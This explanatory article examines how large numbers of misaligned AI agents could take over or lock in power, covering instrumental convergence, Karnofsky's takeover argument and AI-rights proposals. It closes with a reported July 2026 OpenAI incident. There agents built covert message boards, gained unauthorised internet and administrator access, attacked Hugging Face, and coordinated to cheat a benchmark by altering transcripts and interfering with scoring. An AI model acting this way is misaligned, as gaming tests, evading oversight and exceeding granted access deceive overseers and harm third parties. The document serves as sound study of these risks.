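# Irreversible lock-in from large numbers of advanced AI agents with misaligned goals

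## What lock-in by misaligned AI agents means

Lock-in by misaligned AI agents is a hypothetical outcome in which large numbers of highly capable AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, gain more power than any human institution can check, and hold it for so long that people never get another chance to change course. The worry that machines could slip out of human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The difference now is that companies run many AI systems at once and let them act with little supervision.

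### Agents, copies and unintended goals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a software bug, while an agent assigned to fix the bug opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until something works. An agent runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Once a developer has the weights, starting another instance, or copy, requires only the processing power (compute) to run it. Copies with the same weights can do different tasks, such as auditing accounts and writing software, and each may have no record of what the others did.

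Developers shape an AI agent's goals indirectly, by setting tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so an agent can score well without doing what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an example in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes as low as possible. The agent learned to stop watering and put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any dry tomatoes. Getting a high score in training or testing by means the developers did not intend is called reward hacking.

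An agent can also learn the wrong goal while scoring well in training. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had always meant getting the coin, so an agent with either goal could score perfectly.

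A misaligned goal is a goal that an AI system pursues but its developers or users did not intend and would reject. "Goal" here describes behaviour, meaning that the system keeps steering towards some result and works around obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. This definition includes harmless cases, such as Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To be a cause for concern, a system must also pursue its misaligned goal in a dangerous way.

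### Why different goals can call for the same means

An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to sell shoes have different goals, but both would do better with more compute and money, and neither can make progress once switched off. Things worth seeking because they help with many other goals are called instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present goals from changing), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

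Goal-content integrity is the least obvious item and perhaps the most awkward for developers. If they retrain an agent to drop its goal, the agent will stop pursuing it and the goal is less likely to be achieved, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid retraining. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting or working around them. The thesis implies that developers cannot assume an agent will be corrigible.

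Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads only to shutdown, while the right path leads to a choice among three other outcomes. If we know nothing about the agent's goal and treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely, the top-ranked outcome lies on the right in three cases out of four. Under most goals, the agent therefore does best by taking the path that keeps more options open, even if none of those goals includes survival.

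Even if power would be useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad's paper is largely about this gap. Money helps with nearly everything people want, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The toy example is also a weak guide to what agents will do, because it picks goals at random and developers do not. Even the abstract argument is weaker than it looks, since *The Veto Variable* reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards self-preservation.

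Later evidence weakens another of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad takes as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to exploit crude wording. But a system can explain a rule correctly and still break it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents behaved between May and July 2026. In September, it concluded that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal it. The objection about degree still stands, since cheating on a test and hiding it is far less extreme than seeking power over humanity.

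*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often current agents use such means in seven realistic office-style tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions. In one, an agent had to save a machine-learning run before a cost-control system terminated it. It could export the work and request an extension, or disable the shutdown control. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, agents took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like cutting corners to finish a job than a general tendency to seek power. It also means that ordinary obstacles, which will be common in any large deployment,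 are enough to trigger the behaviour.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control when general-purpose AI systems, whether one or many, run beyond anybody's control and people could win it back only at extreme cost or not at all. They name three conditions:

- The systems have sufficient capabilities, such as deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when they are under test, and carrying out long plans.
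- They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. Misalignment is the more common concern, though a person could also instruct a system to undermine control.
- People deploy them in an environment that gives them the opportunity. What counts is how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do.

The last condition is easy to underrate. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with a cloud-computing account may run on identical weights, but only the agent with the account can start new copies of itself.

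Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about how capable AI systems will become, how they will behave and how they will be deployed, so people who agree about today's evidence can still reach very different conclusions.

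In a February 2026 review, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. In September Bengio, who chaired the review and co-chairs the UN panel, said that a real system that summer had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe case. It also uses a looser definition, under which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that evades its restrictions for a weekend could meet that definition without coming close to the stricter one.

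Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Both readings can be right on the three-condition account, because poor oversight supplies the environment and misalignment supplies the propensity. They still disagree about who should be held accountable for the failure and which condition to address first. A company can tighten permissions now, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's goals.

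*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most definitions of loss of control for focusing on control over the AI, when people mostly care about other things, such as a reliable food supply. It proposes defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the freedom to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts that work toward roughly the same ends. On this view, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They can also keep control of what matters to them without directing every AI system.

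This definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, so the term doesn't distinguish the irreversible cases. Still, the part about re-setting goals is useful for thinking about permanence. A failed farming policy is a setback, which is different from permanently losing the ability to choose another farming policy.

### Catastrophe, takeover and lock-in

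Writers on AI risk often conflate catastrophe, takeover and lock-in, though each can happen without the others. A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human institutions against people's will. Lock-in means that a feature of the world becomes very likely to persist for a very long time, whatever people later want.

Suppose the software running a continent's power grid fails in a cold January. Tens of thousands of people die before engineers remove the software and restart the grid by hand. This is a catastrophe but not lock-in, because no AI system held power over anyone and electricity is restored by spring.

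Suppose that agents seize the networks of a small country's ministries and banks and dictate policy for three weeks without hurting anyone. Neighbouring states then cut power to the data centres involved, and the elected government returns. This is a takeover but not lock-in, because it is reversed.

Lock-in can happen without a seizure of power or a disaster. It could happen if every nation voted freely to have AI agents enforce a shared constitution with no procedure for amending it. Life under it might be comfortable, but if most people wanted to change one clause three generations later, they couldn't.

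*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the example. The scheme thus puts permanence and maximum severity in the same category, and it leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to include. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability, suddenly or gradually, to influence the decisions that shape their future. The scheme therefore has no obvious category for a world where people are alive, and perhaps well fed, but permanently have no say in those decisions.

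No past regime is a clear example of permanence, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. Software need not age, and Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for extremely long periods.

### What large numbers add

A single misaligned agent on a single server is a security problem. Thousands of copies are harder to oversee, because they can divide a job and work on the pieces in parallel, day and night, while the people overseeing them still read at human speed. Adding agents doesn't speed up a chemical reaction that takes a month, but work done entirely on computers has fewer such limits.

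Copies also share flaws. Suppose a company uses ten AI reviewers to check an agent's work, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. All ten would miss the same action about once in ten billion if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot. However, a developer who finds the flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and can retrain the model once.

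Having many copies can help misaligned agents survive attempts to shut them down. If each attempt to stop a copy succeeds 99% of the time and a thousand copies are running, about ten will be left on average. The chance of stopping every one is roughly 1 in 23,000, assuming the attempts are independent. If all the copies run in one data centre, a single switch may shut them all down. Large numbers protect the copies only when they are spread over hardware that no single operator controls. A group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission is called a rogue deployment. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model copied what the researchers presented as its own weights to new servers, but they also report that models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

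None of this shows that copies would act together, since they have different tasks and information, and one might report another. Bengio and colleagues raise collusion and correlated failures among agents as a concern, but say the evidence was still limited in February 2026.

### The chain of conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the broader argument about power-seeking AI into six premises, which Thorstad sets out. They run from the feasibility of building powerful agents, through the incentives to build them and the difficulty of aligning them, to power-seeking, the disempowerment of humanity and existential catastrophe. Lock-in by large numbers of agents needs a somewhat different chain:

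1. Misaligned goals. Many agents pursue goals that people would reject, strongly enough to override their instructions.
2. Common action. The agents work together, or at least do not expose one another.
3. Persistence. They keep running after people notice and try to stop them.
4. Decisive power. Between them they can overrule governments, companies and armies.
5. Permanence. The resulting order survives human resistance, technical faults and conflict among the agents themselves.
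6. Failed prevention. Neither safeguards beforehand nor emergency measures afterwards break the chain in time.

Splitting the argument into six conditions shows how much the overall estimate depends on the probability given to each. Someone who gives each condition a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 53% for the whole, while someone who gives each 50% gets less than 2%. Multiplying six separately judged probabilities will tend to give too low a figure, because the conditions are related. For example, the skills that help agents evade shutdown would also help them gain power. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. The passive kind doesn't require agents to act together or seize power,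 so it may remain a risk even if those two conditions are unlikely.

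## Karnofsky's argument from numbers: could copies of one AI defeat humanity?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI agents could gain decisive power through large numbers, even though they have no armies or territory. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, he leaves aside why AI systems might turn on people. He assumes that they all do so together and considers whether they would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

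### From human-level skill to overwhelming numbers

Many earlier arguments relied on superintelligence. Bostrom, for example, imagined a system so far ahead of people that it could design better versions of itself, manipulate human psychology and develop weapons that no army could resist. Anyone who doubts that intelligence buys that much can reject the argument at the start. Karnofsky assumes much less: an AI system that can do whatever a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. The argument then runs as follows:

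1. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so whoever has just trained one can run a very large number of copies on the same hardware.
2. The copies earn money as programmers, scientists or traders, and the money buys or rents more hardware.
3. Other copies find ways to use compute more efficiently, so that each chip runs more of them. Together with the earnings, this could bring the population into the billions.
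4. The agents secure a base that people cannot easily shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters".
5. From there they build or take over enough military equipment and computer systems to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they had no bodies here.

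The base is the hardest part to picture. Karnofsky suggests that human allies who had been deceived, threatened or promised a reward could rent property and servers for the agents. The base would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not notice it. Agents could also stay on a company's own servers and hide what they were doing, or make a deal with a government. Once the base had enough weapons, states might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

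Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doesn't think they will be enough. In revolutions, people often start fighting suddenly once they see that others will join them. Keeping the number of agents low may not help much. If most of the world's compute is not running human-level AI, a single escaped agent that can rent or break into servers has room to multiply and few competitors. Carl Shulman describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

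### How many copies?

Karnofsky estimates that about 300 million copies could run for a year. He bases this on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how much compute human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time for one copy, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies running for one year. That many copies would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The figures assume that such a system arrives around 2036. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a later date and an even larger population.

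A standard rule of thumb for language models gives a far smaller number. Let N be the number of weights that a model uses to process one token (a word or part of a word), and let D be the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, and running the model takes about 2N operations per token. The training compute therefore buys

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

With D at 30 trillion, that is 90 trillion tokens. An agent producing ten tokens a second nonstop would produce about 316 million a year, so the training compute could run about 285,000 agents for a year. That is the population of a medium-sized city, and about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

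The gap depends on how much training the model needs for its size. The size itself, N, cancels out because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. At ten tokens a second, the compute Karnofsky assumes for running each copy corresponds to a model with 5 trillion weights. Spending 10^30 operations on training that model would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, about 1,100 times as many as in the worked example. In effect, Karnofsky assumes that human-level skill takes an extremely long training run. If it takes a shorter one, human-level AI would need less compute to build, but the compute freed up after training would run fewer copies.

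Several things could move the smaller figure:

- Agent-years are not the same as agents running at once. If the training run lasted three months, the same hardware could run about 1.1 million agents simultaneously.
- An agent can work around the clock, which gives it more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.
- Training by trial and error adds compute that 6ND leaves out, and smaller models with similar skills would be cheaper to run. Both raise the number.
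- An agent that has to produce 100 tokens a second to be useful cuts it to 28,500. Reading long documents and inefficient use of chips reduce it further.

The hardware from one training run is also a poor guide to how much hardware exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimated that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on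 today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though delays in building data centres could push that back. The AI 2027 scenario's *Compute Forecast* has fewer but faster agents, with about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed on 6% of a leading company's compute.

Counts of agents in use are lower and less clear. The research firm IDC put the number of active agents worldwide at 28.6 million in 2025 and expected 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion by 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026). TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million for China in 2026, only about 6% of IDC's world total, probably because the two counts use different definitions. These figures combine agents from many developers doing many different jobs, so they don't show that a single population of human-level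 copies exists. But Karnofsky's assumption that there would be hardware for hundreds of millions of agents looks much less speculative than it did in 2022.

### Who runs the machines?

People own the data centres, supply the power and can switch both off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder, but thinks a fairly modest amount of protected hardware could house a huge population of AIs. Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs makes this doubtful. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could run ten copies at best, so 300 million copies would need 30 million chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. A secret base with a thousand chips would hold 10,000 copies, which could do a lot of damage but would be far fewer than the human population.

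A smaller agent that uses 100 billion weights per token and produces ten tokens a second needs only 2 × 10^12 operations a second. The same thousand chips could then run up to 500,000 agents, although memory limits would reduce that number in practice. Whether a hidden base could matter therefore depends heavily on how small a human-level agent can be. If such agents stay large, most of them have to remain in data centres run by companies that trust them, and the takeover depends on deceiving those companies for a long time.

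The agents would also need physical work done, such as replacing failed chips, repairing leaking cooling systems and fuelling power stations. Karnofsky argues that they could use human allies, remotely operated robots and any weapons that armed forces had already put under AI control. These might be enough to win a fight, but keeping a chip industry going afterwards is a much larger job. Agents that got rid of people before robots could do that job would soon run out of working hardware. This gives them a reason to wait, which protects people only until robots can do the work.

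Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance doesn't help if the AI systems all cooperate against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the systems would cooperate.

### Would copies share a purpose?

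Copies of one AI can have identical weights without sharing a goal. If every copy wants as many theorems proved as possible, each gains from any other copy's success, and it hardly matters which of them survives. But if every copy wants to keep itself running, the copies are rivals for the same chips. Carlsmith, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, likens such copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist.

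Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. The score is zero if all the agents share one goal, as a thousand theorem-provers would. If a large population divides evenly among G mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (G − 1)/G, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. A thousand copies that each wanted all the hardware for themselves would score 1.

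A high score doesn't rule out cooperation, though. Carlsmith points out that AIs with different goals might make a deal that each expects to benefit from. They may not need to communicate. An AI that checks another's work can approve something it recognises as dangerous because it expects the same in return. People can make this harder by monitoring what copies send each other, and by using a checker from a company with different training methods, since its faults are less likely to match those of the AI it checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did cooperate towards a goal that nobody had intended.

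Agents can also defeat people without cooperating with each other. In Carlsmith's example, one company's model goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model goes rogue too, for its own reasons. The two might later fight each other, but people would already have lost control of both.

Large numbers could also help the defenders. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky suggests that an automated workforce might do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months. Well-behaved agents could then outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. This works only if the agents doing the research are unable or unwilling to sabotage it.

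### When would seeking power be worth it?

Karnofsky's essay doesn't try to explain why agents would attack. Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in the way that people worry about:

- **Agency.** The AI can make plans, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it sticks to them, and it considers going rogue as one of its options.
- **Motivation.** It cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen compute.
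- **Incentives.** Given everything it cares about, its best rogue option is better than its best permitted one.

Carlsmith thinks developers are on course to meet the first two, or something close to them, because a good automated employee has to plan and care about results. Incentives are less certain. For example, an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system might think she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Even if she succeeds, she will have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run, and if she fails, she may go to prison. Whether the theft is worth it also depends on how much she likes her job.

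As a rough formula, let p be the chance of success and A the value the agent places on the power it would gain. Let I be its aversion to the steps required, F its aversion to a failed attempt, and S the value of its best permitted option. Going rogue is then worthwhile when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

If A is 100, I is 20, F is 60 and S is 10, the agent needs a more than 50% chance of success. If making honest work more rewarding raises S to 38, the agent needs a more than 70% chance. The instrumental convergence thesis is relevant only to A.

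A large, coordinated population has a higher chance of success, p. As p approaches 1, the fear of failure drops out of the formula. Carlsmith adds that agents with many easy routes to power can probably find one that doesn't offend their inhibitions, so the inhibition term, I, shrinks as well. Even a mild preference for power may then be enough for them to seek it. With less overwhelming agents, all the terms matter, and people can work on any of them.

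Carlsmith still expects the default path to lead to what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people keep their power only if restrictions on AI hold or the AIs choose not to seek power. Using other powerful AIs to restrain the strongest one may prevent a takeover by a single system, but people would then be relying on those other AIs not to join a takeover.

### Making trade more attractive than conflict

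The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to raise S by law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), they argue that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property, so if it has a misaligned goal, the owner has strong reason to retrain or replace it, and the state will back the owner. The AI can therefore expect to lose everything it is working towards unless it acts first. Threatening to punish it provides no further deterrence, since it already expects to be shut down.

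Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. For people, "attack" means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

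If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both held back. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that an attack can benefit the attacker, that striking first is an advantage, and that war destroys much of what both sides want.

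Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. It transfers value from people to AIs, so people would always be tempted to take it back. It also keeps the peace only for some payoffs, because people must give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. That is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people, but not if it is worth 3,999.

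A peace treaty would not work either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much like the rights companies have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for some compute to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the trades can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 a surprise attack would have brought.

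| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

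The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that the parties are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts future gains for less than present ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from a surprise attack. A trading economy with millions of deals a day might well meet that condition, but a small constant risk that the other side will break the peace has the same effect as discounting.

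There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite lower levels of religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But AIs, unlike these groups, could copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to replicate without oversight, because the AI population could quickly outgrow the human one and upset the incentives for peace. They would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves and any broad right to privacy.

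### Agents that no longer need the bargain

AIs will keep trading with people only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save its compute for primes.

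The example works because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy were the scarce resource, every person would be using up something the AI wanted, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same objection. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both parties continue to exist, but horses were still sent to the glue factory once their work was worth less than their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that conquest can be more profitable than trade, even when trade is profitable. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, but they may have gained more by taking the land.

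As one side gets stronger, the other can expect worse terms from a peace deal. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from a war and people could expect 4%, so a deal would leave people with between 4% and 24%. If the AIs were certain to win without destroying anything, no split would be better for both sides than war.

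Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to AIs that strong. Their proposal is for moderately powerful systems. They think war with these is almost certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst postpone it. That conclusion depends on the first table being right. If many of these agents would never have attacked, because their inhibitions were strong or their ambitions small, then property rights would give them wealth without preventing a war. Postponement could also do harm, because an agent that can legally earn money and buy hardware can lawfully carry out the second step of Karnofsky's argument. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, including bans on unsupervised self-improvement and on buying weapons or political influence. They also favour an imperfect off-switch, since even a moderate chance of shutdown keeps an attack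 very risky for the AI.

Other proposals differ on how much people should be able to take back after giving AIs rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the compute they need, arguing that they would stay loyal partly because the law protected them from each other. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance conflicting rights, so people could give an AI rights and still lawfully shut it down if it became dangerous. The first proposal carries a greater risk of lock-in because, if the rights turned out to be a mistake, people would no longer own the weights they needed to retrain, whereas the second would let them correct it.

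## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: unplanned cooperation towards an unintended goal

Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI agents would cooperate against the wishes of the people running them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did so on a large scale, though they were trying to pass a test, not defeat humanity. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

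Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on August 26. One is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and records for it. The other, OpenAI's technical report, covers a longer period, from the first stray file in April to the shutdown of the models in late July.

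### The first message board

On May 8, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way out and tried to break through Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared. It failed but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that its own environment lacked. It reasoned that some other agent might have the database and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

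Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By May 26, they had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly thanks to tips on the board. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the store.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this. Around May 26, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Responders discovered that agents had administrator control only after the agents' traffic crashed the store on July 4. They replaced the store with a fresh installation on July 6,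 which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand that agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed the next day.

### How the board came back

OpenAI was now testing an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The model kept what it had learned in training even though the messages had been erased. It had been trained while the first board and the route to the internet were working, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels like these. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

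About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done that way. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A persistent agent that could not solve its task and still had time had reason to look for another way to get the flag.

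OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. On the evening of July 8, an agent with the handle PHASEONE10841 asked other agents for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Unknown to this agent, others had started a smaller message board by a different method about five hours before its request, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

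Many of the messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often understood them immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work.

### Fooling a check that did not exist

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected a second check in which an automated scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because the scorer might find where the flag first appeared in their transcripts.

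OpenAI had no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

About ten hours after the board began, another copy arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It assigned agents to three lines of work: replacing impossible targets with easier ones, altering transcripts, and interfering with the scoring. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Most assignments still came from other agents, so removing the coordinator would probably not have stopped the project.

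The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared work, asked each other to wait, and vetoed risky steps. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from a backup. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

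These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Others confidently announced theories about when their machines would reset, which turned out to be wrong at the next resets. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, but it could not tell how much the coordination helped them overall and how much it distracted them.

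### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board after submission. If the program malfunctioned, it could ruin the agent's result, and any information it sent would arrive too late to help that agent.

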